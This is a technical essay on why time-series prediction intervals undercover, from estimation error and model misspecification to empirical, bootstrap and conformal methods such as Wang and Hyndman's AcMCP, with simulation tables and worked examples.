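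Changing variance does not lower average coverage much unless shocks are larger in the forecast period than in the fitting period. Forecast errors in the competition were larger than fitted errors, which could be due to larger shocks or to overfitting. A model fitted to past data matches some of their random variation, which makes its residuals too small. Chatfield describes an experiment he ran with Faraway in which neural networks forecast monthly airline passengers. The standard deviation of the one-step-ahead errors was typically about twice as large on new data as on the fitting data. A 95% interval based on the smaller figure would contain about 67% of outcomes. The ratio was even larger for networks with more parameters. Larger shocks would have affected all the networks, so the difference between them suggests overfitting.

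### Estimated parameters

Parameter uncertainty is the easiest of Chatfield's causes to isolate, because an analyst can simulate series from a known model and change only whether the forecaster knows its coefficients. Helske and Nyblom (2015) did this for autoregressions in *Improved Frequentist Prediction Intervals for Autoregressive Models by Simulation*. To correct for parameter uncertainty, they draw many plausible sets of coefficients and shock variances, calculate the forecast distribution for each, and average the results. The table gives the coverage of 90% intervals for two AR(1) models they fitted to yearly GDP growth from 1962 to 2001.

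| Model | Coefficient | Standard, 1 step | Standard, 10 steps | Corrected, 1 step | Corrected, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.35 | 88.3% | 88.1% | 90.0% | 90.6% |
| Spain | 0.65 | 88.1% | 85.0% | 89.9% | 89.2% |

Intervals lose more coverage at longer horizons when correlation in the series fades slowly. One reason is that least squares underestimates positive coefficients in short series, on average by about (1 + 3φ)/n, where φ is the true coefficient and n is the number of observations. With 30 observations and a true coefficient of 0.9, the estimate would typically be near 0.78. If the shocks have a variance of 1, the analyst would then calculate a long-run variance of 2.6 instead of 5.3. With 100 observations and a coefficient of 0.5, Helske and Nyblom found that standard intervals had roughly the right coverage even ten steps ahead.

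Error in an estimated trend reduces coverage more, as in the technology-cost forecasts. Hyndman gives the example of a random walk with a trend, estimated from 50 observations and forecast 40 steps ahead. Under the formula h + h²/m, the forecast variance is 1.82 times the variance used for the standard 95% interval, which would therefore contain 85% of outcomes. One function in his R forecasting package allows for uncertainty in the trend, but another that fits the same model does not.

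Seasonal models also have many more quantities to estimate. Snyder, Ord and Koehler (1997), in *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models*, simulated the Holt–Winters method, a form of exponential smoothing with a level, a trend and a seasonal pattern. With quarterly data, this method needs six starting values and three smoothing constants. They divided actual coverage by nominal coverage and averaged the ratios over 90%, 95% and 99% intervals and horizons up to eight quarters. A ratio of 100% means coverage was right on average.

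| Observations | Standard interval | With allowance for estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 68% | 89% |
| 36 | 83% | 91% |
| 72 | 92% | 95% |

These losses are much larger than we would expect if parameter uncertainty were a minor problem, as Chatfield thought. The models for the quarterly series in Gardner's sample were fitted to an average of 38 observations, so estimation error could be an important reason their intervals were narrow.

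Estimation error probably isn't the main reason coverage was low across the whole sample. Normal 95% intervals contained 78% of outcomes for seasonal series. Gardner's figures imply about 84% for nonseasonal quarterly and monthly series, which need fewer estimates. Estimating the seasonal pattern could explain the 6-point difference, but coverage for the nonseasonal series was still 11 points too low. Coverage was only 57% for series with fewer than 20 fitted observations. Above that, length made little difference, with coverage of 80% both for series with 20 to 29 observations and for those with more than 60. However, the longest series were probably mostly monthly and so had more seasonal effects to estimate.

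### Shocks that are not normal

Replacing the normal distribution does not help much on its own. Ellis repeated his M3 test, this time drawing simulated future shocks from each model's residuals, which preserves any skewness or heavy tails. Coverage of the 95% intervals fell slightly, from 90% to 88% for exponential smoothing and from 88% to 86% for ARIMA. Helske and Nyblom simulated two kinds of heavy-tailed shocks, and coverage usually fell by about one percentage point or less. Snyder and colleagues gave a fifth of the shocks twice the usual standard deviation, and the effect on coverage was negligible.

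Even so, the competition errors included far more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. Gardner also calculated wider intervals, which extended 4.47 standard deviations either side of the forecast instead of 1.96. Normal errors with about 2.5 times the measured variance would explain the 78% coverage of his narrower intervals, but the wider ones would then have contained 99.5% of outcomes. They contained 96.4%, so errors large enough to fall outside them were about seven times as common as they would have been under that normal distribution.

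Many of these errors probably came from forecasts that failed for a whole series rather than from single large shocks. In Ellis's M3 test, a few series had every outcome outside the interval. Pooling such series with ones that were forecast well gives the combined errors heavy tails, even if the shocks in each series are normal. Using the residuals to choose a different multiplier would not have prevented these failures, because the residuals come from the period when the model still worked.

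### Choosing the wrong model

In *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope*, Ellis used a simulation to isolate the effect of model choice. He generated 10,000 series of 100 observations from an ARIMA(1,1,1), a model in which each change in the series depends on the previous change and the two latest shocks. He fitted models to the first 90 observations and forecast the last ten. When he specified the correct numbers of lags and the correct level of differencing (how many times to replace the series by its changes), coverage was only just below the nominal 80% and 95%. When the software selected these automatically, coverage was noticeably lower, and the shortfall grew with the horizon.

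The shocks in this simulation were uncorrelated and normal, with constant variance, so a shortfall in coverage that grows with the horizon does not by itself show that the true shocks are correlated. Ellis suspected that the choice of differencing caused most of the shortfall. In his model, a shock of 1 eventually raises the level by 3 permanently. If the software treats the series as returning to a mean, the effect of each shock fades in the fitted model.

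Chatfield gives a real example in which two models fitted the same data plausibly but produced very different intervals. One was an AR(2), which returns to its mean, and the other was an ARIMA(1,1,0), an autoregression in the changes. In a constructed example, the first model is an AR(2) with coefficients 1.45 and −0.475, and the second is an AR(1) in the changes with coefficient 0.5. If the shock variance is the same, their intervals are equally wide one step ahead. The models are hard to tell apart from a short record because the first returns to its mean by only about 5% a step. But the second model's interval is 23% wider at ten steps, 50% wider at 20 and twice as wide at 40.

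Model uncertainty can be larger than the uncertainty within a model. Chatfield cites Draper's 1995 study of ten econometric models that used data up to 1980 to forecast the 1990 oil price. The forecasts were often very different, and none of the ten intervals contained the actual price. Draper estimated that uncertainty about the future within the selected model accounted for only about 20% of the total predictive variance. If the total variance is five times the model's own, a nominal 95% interval contains about 62% of outcomes. The 20% figure is not a general estimate, because it comes from one forecast of a price that is unusually hard to predict. It also depends on which models the analyst considers, since ten similar models would make the uncertainty look much smaller.

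### Models that change

A model that fits past data well can forecast poorly if the series then changes. Gardner describes a quarterly series whose trend changed drastically after the fitting period. Only three of the next eight outcomes fell inside the normal 95% intervals. He considers such changes to be one reason forecast errors in the competition were larger than fitted errors.

Correcting intervals for one cause of misses may not protect them against another. Helske and Nyblom forecast British and Spanish GDP growth for 2002 to 2011 using data up to 2001. Growth in 2009 fell below the 90% intervals for both countries, whether or not the intervals allowed for estimation error. The British interval would have needed a nominal coverage of 99.84% to include the 2009 figure. Growth in 2010 and 2011 was well inside the intervals again, which suggests a single extreme event, although Helske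 and Nyblom thought a lasting change was still possible given the euro crisis.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

The same correlated residuals could come from correlated shocks, a missing lag or a change in the mean. Suppose shocks are uncorrelated with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean rises by 2 halfway through the record. An analyst who assumes a constant mean will estimate it about halfway between the two levels, so residuals will average −1 in the first half and +1 in the second. Over the whole record, their variance will be 2 and the covariance between neighbours 1, a correlation of 0.5.

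The causes can also make each other worse. Helske and Nyblom cite Clements and Hendry's view that parameter uncertainty rarely causes serious forecast failure by itself but may matter more when the model is also wrong. Separate percentages for each cause would therefore not add up to the whole shortfall. In the M-competition data, the shortfall seems to come mainly from model choice, overfitting and later changes, given its size at one step and the fact that Gardner's measured variances did not close the gap at longer horizons.

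### Gardner's wider intervals

Gardner proposed widening every interval enough to allow for all these causes without identifying them. He used Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the probability of a value more than k standard deviations from the mean to 1/k² for any distribution with a finite variance. Setting this limit to 5% gives k = 4.47, so the interval is 2.3 times as wide as the normal one. In the 1,001 series, these nominal 95% intervals contained 96.4% of outcomes.

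The inequality guarantees at least 95% coverage only if the forecaster has the right mean and variance, and in these data the estimated variance was too low, so the inequality does not explain this success. If the variance had been right and the errors normal, intervals this wide would have contained more than 99.99% of outcomes. The extra width happened to offset the larger errors in the forecast period, and Gardner acknowledged that it might not do so in other data. Even in these data, coverage fell from 98.6% at one step to 93.3% at six, below 95%, and was only 83% for the yearly series in the smaller sample.

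Chatfield objected that 95% intervals can become so wide that they have little practical use except to show that the future is very uncertain. He preferred normal intervals with a nominal coverage of 90% or perhaps 80%, which depend less on extreme errors. But choosing a lower nominal coverage does not make it accurate. In Gardner's results, normal 90% intervals contained 73% of outcomes, and this 17-point shortfall was the same as for the 95% intervals.

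Gardner's 90% Chebyshev intervals extended 3.16 standard deviations either side of the forecast and contained 92% of outcomes, so a true 95% interval for these series would need a multiplier of about 4, about twice the multiplier for a normal distribution. 95% coverage therefore requires a width close to Gardner's. A manager who finds intervals that wide useless could keep the normal 95% interval and describe it as containing slightly under 80% of outcomes, as it did for these series.

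Ellis calculated one interval from exponential smoothing and another from ARIMA, then used the lower of the two lower limits and the higher of the two upper limits. This widens the interval a lot when the models disagree and only slightly when they agree. On the M3 data, the combined 95% intervals contained 94% of outcomes and the 80% intervals contained 83%. The method becomes less reliable with more models, because one bad model is enough to make the interval far too wide. Ellis's slides show this with a combination of five.

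## Intervals built from past forecast errors instead of a formula

Gardner measured each model's errors on the same data he had used to fit it, which made the errors too small. An older method, published by Williams and Goodman in 1971, uses only errors from forecasts of data not used to fit the model. They tested it on monthly counts of business telephone lines. As Chatfield describes it, they fitted a model to the first part of the record and forecast the rest, then added one observation to the fitting data and repeated the process until the record ended. They set the interval limits at each horizon from the forecast errors at that horizon. For a 90% interval, the limits would be the forecast plus the 5th and 95th percentiles of those errors.

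Because the method used percentiles, the errors did not have to be normal. The telephone errors were closer to a gamma distribution, which is skewed. Forecasters were slow to adopt the method, and Gardner (1988), who knew of no applications since 1971, blamed the tedious calculations. Computers have removed that obstacle. There is still reason to use the method, because Makridakis and Winkler (1989), in *Sampling distributions of post-sample forecasting errors*, found quite large differences between errors on new data and the residuals of fitted models.

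### The procedure step by step

Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical prediction intervals revisited*, analysed a version that always fits the model to the same number of observations. Suppose an analyst has 120 monthly observations and wants an 80% interval ten months ahead:

1. Fit the model to months 1 to 30, forecast month 40 and record the error.
2. Move everything forward by one month, so that the model uses months 2 to 31 to forecast month 41. Continue until the forecast is for month 120.
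3. Sort the errors and find their 10th and 90th percentiles.
4. Fit the model to the last 30 months, forecast month 130, and add the two percentiles to the forecast.

If the forecast is 50 and the percentiles are −4 and 6, the interval runs from 46 to 56. It extends further above the forecast than below it because the model's past forecasts tended to be too low, so the method corrects for bias as well as setting the width. With n observations and a window of w, the method produces n − w − h + 1 errors at horizon h. When n − w is 90, that gives 90 errors at one month and 81 at ten.

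The window has a fixed length so that every forecast is fitted to the same amount of data and has similar estimation error. If the fitting data grew, as in Williams and Goodman's version, the early errors would contain more estimation error than the final forecast. A fixed window's drawback is that the final forecast uses only 30 of the 120 observations. In simulations, Lee and Scholtes found that windows of 20 to 30 observations worked well for a record of this length.

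The coverage of these intervals provably approaches the stated level as the record grows, whichever forecasting model the analyst uses. The main condition is that the series is stationary, meaning that its statistical properties stay the same over time. An analyst should therefore first remove trends and seasonal patterns, for example by forecasting changes instead of levels.

### Correlated shocks and long horizons

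A past four-step error combines four shocks as they occurred. If neighbouring shocks tend to have the same sign, they add up in the recorded errors, and the average squared error includes every cross term that the standard formula leaves out. For the AR(1) fitted to a series with correlated shocks, a long record of four-step errors would give the true variance of 3.58 instead of the formula's 2.79, even if the analyst did not know the shocks were correlated.

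It is hard to collect enough errors. Of the 81 ten-month errors in the example, at most nine can be chosen so that no two share a future shock. For a random walk, 81 overlapping ten-step errors give about as precise an estimate of the variance as 12 independent ones, so the estimated standard deviation has a standard error of about 20%. The errors also tend to lie closer to their own average than to the true one, because a few large shocks affect many of them at once. This makes the estimated variance about 12% too low on average. The problem is worse for a 95% interval, because only about two of the 81 errors lie beyond each limit, and both may come from the same shock.

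Lee and Scholtes simulated series of 120 observations and compared the standard formula with percentiles of past errors. The table gives the actual coverage of 80% intervals.

| True series | Fitted model | Method | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1), coefficient 0.85 | AR(1) | Formula | 79% | 77% | 75% | 74% |
| AR(1), coefficient 0.85 | AR(1) | Past errors | 78% | 76% | 75% | 73% |
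| AR(1), coefficient 0.85 | Random walk | Formula | 80% | 83% | 86% | 92% |
| AR(1), coefficient 0.85 | Random walk | Past errors | 78% | 78% | 78% | 76% |
| Random walk | AR(1) | Formula | 78% | 75% | 73% | 67% |
| Random walk | AR(1) | Past errors | 78% | 76% | 74% | 71% |

Intervals built from past errors have no advantage when the model is right. They help most when the analyst misjudges whether the series returns to a mean, an easy mistake with a short record. In another simulation, Lee and Scholtes made every forecast too high by one standard deviation of the shocks. The one-step coverage of the formula's intervals fell to 59%, while that of intervals built from past errors stayed at 78%.

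They also fitted an AR(1) to a series that needed three lags, which leaves the fitted model's shocks correlated. Coverage three steps ahead was 77% with both methods. This is weak evidence that correlation is harmless, because the variance ratio is only 1.03 at three steps. The ratio is 1.12 at two steps, but they did not report results for two steps.

Real exchange rates, which adjust for differences in inflation, are a natural test because economists disagree about whether they return to a mean. Lee and Scholtes studied nine currencies against the dollar, using 120 months of data at a time. One month ahead, 80% intervals from the AR(1) formula contained 76% to 83% of outcomes, and those built from past errors contained 76% to 84%. Further ahead, the formula's coverage depended heavily on the currency and on whether the model was an AR(1) or a random walk, while the coverage of intervals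 built from past errors hardly depended on the model. Lee and Scholtes recommend at least 120 observations for horizons of up to ten steps.

The main weakness is that the limits reflect average conditions. The past errors come from both calm and turbulent periods, so the interval has nearly the same width in both.

### A separate regression for each horizon

Past errors can correct the interval around a poor forecast, but they don't change the forecast. Direct forecasting changes the forecast too, by using a different regression for each horizon. To forecast three steps ahead, for example, the analyst regresses each observation on the one three steps earlier. The usual alternative, iterated forecasting, fits a one-step model and feeds each forecast back in to produce the next.

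Take the AR(2) with coefficients 0.8 and −0.5 and a shock variance of 1, and suppose the analyst uses only one lag. The iterated forecast multiplies the latest value by powers of the first autocorrelation: 0.53, 0.28, 0.15 and 0.08. The direct regressions find the actual autocorrelations, which are 0.53, −0.07, −0.33 and −0.22. With γ₀ for the variance of the series and ρₕ for its autocorrelation at distance h, the error variances in a long record are

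direct: γ₀(1 − ρₕ²)

iterated: γ₀(1 − ρₕ²) + γ₀(ρ₁ʰ − ρₕ)²

The extra term is a square, so the iterated forecast can't have the smaller variance here.

| Horizon | Correct AR(2) | Direct, one lag | Iterated, one lag | Variance given by the AR(1) formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 1.85 | 2.09 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 1.66 | 1.67 | 2.09 | 1.82 |
| 4 | 1.74 | 1.77 | 1.94 | 1.85 |

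At two and three steps, the iterated forecast is worse than always forecasting the mean, which has an error variance of 1.86. The direct forecast is 20% better at three steps and almost as good as the correct AR(2). The correct three-step forecast is −0.29 times the latest value minus 0.07 times the one before, so the omitted lag hardly matters at that horizon. *Toward optimal multistep forecasts in non-stationary autoregressions* (2009) gives a case where a three-step regression needs fewer lags than the one-step model.

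The direct method also gives the width of the interval. The residuals of the three-step regression are three-step errors, so their variance includes the effect of any correlation between shocks. But successive residuals cover overlapping periods, which makes them correlated, so the usual standard errors for the coefficients are wrong.

If the one-step model is right, estimating a new coefficient for each horizon wastes information. For an AR(1) with coefficient 0.8 and 50 observations, large-sample theory implies that estimation error adds about 6% to the four-step error variance with direct forecasting and less than 4% with iteration. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* cites evidence that iterated forecasts are typically more accurate unless the model is badly wrong. *Forecasting unstable processes*, however, emphasises that iteration can greatly amplify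 a wrong choice of lags at long horizons. In the AR(2) example, the damage shrinks again after three steps because the series returns to its mean, but it may not shrink in a series where shocks accumulate.

### Resampling the residuals

The bootstrap keeps the fitted model but replaces the normal distribution with the model's own residuals. Pascual, Romo and Ruiz (2004), in *Bootstrap Predictive Inference for ARIMA Processes*, use these steps for an autoregression:

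1. Fit the model and calculate its residuals. Subtract their average and scale them up slightly, because fitting makes residuals too small.
2. Build an artificial series of the same length by running the fitted model with residuals drawn at random, and estimate the coefficients again from that series.
3. Start from the last real observations and run the model forward h steps with the new coefficients, adding a randomly drawn residual at each step.
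4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times and take percentiles of the simulated values at horizon h.

Estimating new coefficients each time accounts for estimation error, and drawing from the residuals preserves any skewness or heavy tails. Earlier bootstrap methods that accounted for estimation error created each artificial series by running the model backwards from the last observations. Pascual and colleagues fix those observations only in step 3, so they don't need to run the model backwards. This makes their method simpler and lets it handle moving-average models.

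The method was tested on an AR(2) process with coefficients 1.75 and −0.76. In the skewed case, 90% of shocks came from a normal distribution centred on −1 and 10% from one centred on 9. The table gives coverage three steps ahead.

| Observations | Normal shocks, 80% interval: formula | Bootstrap | Skewed shocks, 95% interval: formula | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 70.0% | 73.3% | 87.5% | 87.8% |
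| 50 | 75.7% | 76.9% | 91.0% | 91.1% |
| 100 | 78.0% | 78.3% | 92.7% | 93.0% |

The bootstrap improves total coverage only slightly, and mainly in the shortest series. When shocks are skewed, its advantage is that it splits the misses more evenly between the two sides. With 100 observations, 7.2% of outcomes were above the formula's interval and 0.1% were below it, compared with 3.2% above and 3.8% below the bootstrap interval. That difference would matter to a shop that loses sales when demand exceeds its stock, even though the total miss rate is nearly the same.

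One of the larger gains that Pascual and colleagues report is doubtful. For a model of twice-differenced data with normal shocks and 100 observations, their standard 95% interval three steps ahead had an average width of 27.7 and contained 99% of outcomes. The standard formula with the true coefficient gives a width of 19.7. Estimation error is unlikely to produce such a large gap, and the gap did not shrink as the series got longer, so the comparison may contain a calculation error.

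### What shuffling removes

Drawing residuals at random discards their original order. After a large positive residual, the next draw is equally likely to be any residual in the collection, so the simulated shocks are uncorrelated. Shocks for every future date are drawn from the same collection, so their variance is constant. The bootstrap therefore removes the assumption of normality but still assumes that shocks are uncorrelated and have constant variance. In the AR(1) example with correlated shocks, even a bootstrap from a long record would reproduce the formula's variance, which is too small.

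If the analyst adds lags until the residuals are nearly uncorrelated, shuffling them does little harm. In that example, one more lag is enough. The survey of bootstrap methods in *Robust bootstrap prediction intervals for univariate and multivariate autoregressive time series models* (Beyaztas and Shang, 2020) includes a general version of this approach, the AR-sieve bootstrap, in which the analyst uses more lags as the record gets longer. The extra coefficients increase estimation error in short series.

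Drawing blocks of consecutive residuals keeps most of the original order. With blocks of ten, nine out of ten neighbouring pairs stay together, so a correlation of 0.3 becomes 0.27 on average. Longer blocks preserve more of the correlation but provide less variety, since 100 residuals contain only ten separate blocks of ten. Blocks also keep large residuals together, but the first block is drawn without regard to current conditions, so a forecast made in a turbulent week may begin with a block from a calm year.

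A GARCH bootstrap starts from current conditions. The analyst divides each residual by its estimated standard deviation, draws at random from the results, and multiplies each draw by the standard deviation that the GARCH equation gives at that point in the simulated path. If a random walk's shocks start at four times their normal variance and follow the GARCH coefficients used for exchange rates, the standard deviation of the ten-step error is 1.85 times what the standard formula gives. Ordinary resampling would miss this widening. Pascual and colleagues mention GARCH models as an extension of their method, but all their coverage figures are for shocks of constant variance.

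Outliers are a problem in every version because one extreme observation can distort the coefficients, and its residual can then reappear as a shock in the simulated paths. Beyaztas and Shang give such residuals less weight, which produced narrower intervals with competitive coverage in their simulations. Reducing the weight makes sense for a recording error, but if the outlier was a real crisis that could happen again, the narrower interval leaves out that risk.

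### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also starts from past errors, but it uses their ranking to guarantee how often the interval contains the outcome. Suppose an analyst has 99 errors from data that the model was not fitted to, and sorts them by size, ignoring their signs. If the next error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. An interval that extends by the 90th smallest past error on either side of the forecast therefore has a 90% chance of containing the outcome. Under that condition, the result does not depend on the model or the distribution of the errors. A 95% interval needs at least 19 past errors, because with 18, even the largest error gives coverage of only 18/19, or 94.7%.

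The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the errors is equally likely. Errors in a time series usually aren't exchangeable. If the 99 errors come from a calm period and the standard deviation then doubles, a nominal 90% interval contains about 59% of normally distributed outcomes.

Online conformal methods respond to such failures by adjusting the interval as outcomes arrive. In adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, the analyst replaces the target miss rate a with a working rate aₜ and updates it after each outcome:

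aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ(a − mₜ)

Here mₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast the working rate adjusts. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next interval. An outcome inside the interval raises the rate by 0.05 points, so nine such outcomes offset one miss.

Adding up the updates over T forecasts shows why this works in the long run:

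average miss rate − a = (a₁ − aₜ₊₁)/(γT), with t = T

The working rate can't go far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the interval is infinitely wide and never misses, so the rate rises again. Above 1, the interval is empty and always misses, so the rate falls again. The right-hand side therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows, whatever the data. If the working rate starts at the 10% target and γ = 0.005, the miss rate can be at most about 21 percentage points above its target after 100 forecasts, and about 2 points after 1,000.

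### Wang and Hyndman's method for several horizons

A forecaster who looks ten steps ahead has to wait ten periods to see each error, and errors at different horizons share shocks. Wang and Hyndman designed a method called AcMCP, short for autocorrelated multi-step conformal prediction, for this situation. It sets the upper and lower limits separately at each horizon. For a 90% interval, each side has a target miss rate of 5%. Three quantities determine how far a limit is from the forecast:

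- **A running limit.** It moves outwards by 0.95η after a miss on that side and inwards by 0.05η otherwise. The step η is a tenth of the largest recent error on that side.
- **The accumulated excess of misses.** If a limit has had more misses than its target allows, this part pushes it outwards, and the push grows without bound as the excess increases.
- **A forecast of the next error.** This is where the method uses correlation between errors.

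The error forecast is the average of two predictions, one from an MA(h−1) model of past h-step errors and the other from a regression of h-step errors on the shorter-horizon errors of forecasts made on the same date. A positive predicted error raises both limits equally, so it initially shifts the interval without widening it.

The third part mostly corrects for bias in the forecasts, because the correlation between errors adds little. The latest observed h-step error is for today, and the one to predict is h periods later. An MA(h−1) has no correlation at that distance, so it predicts only the estimated average error. The regression adds no new information either, because the shorter-horizon errors from today's forecasts are also unknown and the method has to substitute their predictions.

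Wang and Hyndman's comparison fits this explanation. They simulated the AR(2) with coefficients 0.8 and −0.5 and compared the full method, AcMCP, with a version that had no error forecast. The two sets of limits mostly overlapped over the 500 periods they plotted. At similar coverage, AcMCP's intervals were clearly narrower than those of MPID, a version with a more elaborate error forecast, probably because that forecast added noise.

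### Results by horizon

Wang and Hyndman tested 90% intervals on two simulated and two real series, and the table gives AcMCP's results for three of them. The electricity data are daily demand in the Australian state of Victoria from 2012 to 2014, and the eating-out data are monthly spending in the same state, in millions of dollars. The lowest local coverage is the lowest coverage in any rolling window of consecutive forecasts. Each window has 500 forecasts in the simulation and 100 for electricity.

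| Series | Horizon | Coverage | Lowest local coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated AR(2) | 1 | 90.0% | 89.4% | 3.55 |
| Simulated AR(2) | 2 | 89.9% | 89.0% | 4.68 |
| Simulated AR(2) | 3 | 90.0% | 88.8% | 4.86 |
| Electricity demand | 1 day | 89.2% | 85% | 24.4 |
| Electricity demand | 5 days | 94.8% | 91% | 55.6 |
| Electricity demand | 7 days | 89.8% | 87% | 47.5 |
| Eating out | 1 month | 88.9% | 83% | 65.5 |
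| Eating out | 7 months | 86.5% | 73% | 186.6 |
| Eating out | 11 months | 88.7% | 85% | 233.8 |

Average coverage is close to 90% nearly everywhere, and it does not fall steadily with the horizon as it did in the forecasting competitions. In the simulation, AcMCP's intervals were 8%, 11% and 15% wider than necessary, since the formula with the true AR(2) gives widths of 3.29, 4.21 and 4.24. The coverage of a correct interval over 500 independent forecasts has a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points, and AcMCP's local coverage varied less than that. It was steadier because AcMCP widens its intervals to offset earlier misses, so the steadiness isn't evidence that each interval has the right width for its date.

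Setting each horizon's limits separately can also produce the odd result of a narrower interval at a longer horizon. The average interval for electricity demand was wider at five days than at seven. In the other simulation, of a nonlinear series forecast by a neural network, the three-step interval was wider than the two-step one in only 53% of cases.

For electricity, the formula's intervals contained too many outcomes and were much wider than the conformal ones up to four days ahead. Intervals from simpler conformal methods contained too few outcomes in many windows after September 2014, a problem AcMCP largely avoided. AcMCP's intervals were also narrower than MPID's at every horizon, by 19% at three days and 22% at seven.

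AcMCP compares less favourably with adaptive conformal inference. Wang and Hyndman repeated the tests with a larger γ, which they chose using the test data, giving that method an unfair advantage. For eating out 12 months ahead, its intervals then contained 85.5% of outcomes, compared with 91.6% for AcMCP, but AcMCP's median interval was 64% wider. At seven months, adaptive conformal inference had better coverage (88.7%) and narrower intervals than AcMCP. Much of AcMCP's apparent advantage in the original tests may therefore have come from a γ that was too small.

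### Whether the guarantee covers a turbulent month

Wang and Hyndman prove that AcMCP's coverage at each horizon is at least 90% in the long run, without assuming anything about how the data change. The result depends on the accumulated excess of misses, which can push the limits out as far as necessary, so it holds even if the error forecast is useless. For N forecasts at horizon h, the shortfall in coverage is at most

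2[c·g(N) + h]/N

The term c·g(N) depends on how large the excess of misses must be before the limits move far enough, and it grows more slowly than N. The h accounts for the wait for outcomes. For the roughly 140 eating-out forecasts made 12 months ahead, waiting alone contributes 24/140, or 17 percentage points. The proof therefore can't rule out coverage of 73%, although actual coverage was much better.

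As with exchange rates, coverage can be right on average while the misses cluster in turbulent periods. If 100 of 1,000 daily intervals miss, and 12 of those misses fall in one month of 20 trading days, coverage is 90% overall but 40% in that month. A forecaster who gave an infinitely wide interval on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth would also have 90% coverage.

Wang and Hyndman also derive a bound for shorter periods. For a window of m forecasts made h steps ahead, the delay in seeing outcomes adds 4h/m to the possible shortfall by itself. In a month of 20 daily forecasts made five days ahead, this is 100 percentage points, so the bound gives no guarantee for that month.

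The delay also matters in practice. Suppose each shock lasts one day, forecasts look ten days ahead, and errors triple for 20 days. The forecaster issued the intervals for the first ten of those days before the errors grew, so they contain only about 42% of outcomes. The limits start to widen as the misses become known, but the wider intervals apply only from the 11th day. They also apply to the first ten days after the errors return to normal, when they are too wide. The extra successes on those days help bring average coverage back to 90%, but they don't help anyone who relied on the earlier intervals.

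The local coverage figures can also hide such a month. A 100-day window with 87% coverage contains 13 misses, and if all 13 fell within 30 days, coverage over those days would be 57%.

A GARCH forecast of changing variance could react sooner, because it widens intervals at any horizon after a large shock, before the h-step error is known. The long-run guarantee holds for any error forecast that meets the proof's conditions, so a forecaster could use a GARCH forecast of the error's size in the third part of the method. This would still not help with turbulence that comes without warning. Wang and Hyndman advise that, before using the intervals to set reserves, electricity planners check how often and by how much demand exceeded the upper limit in high-demand periods.
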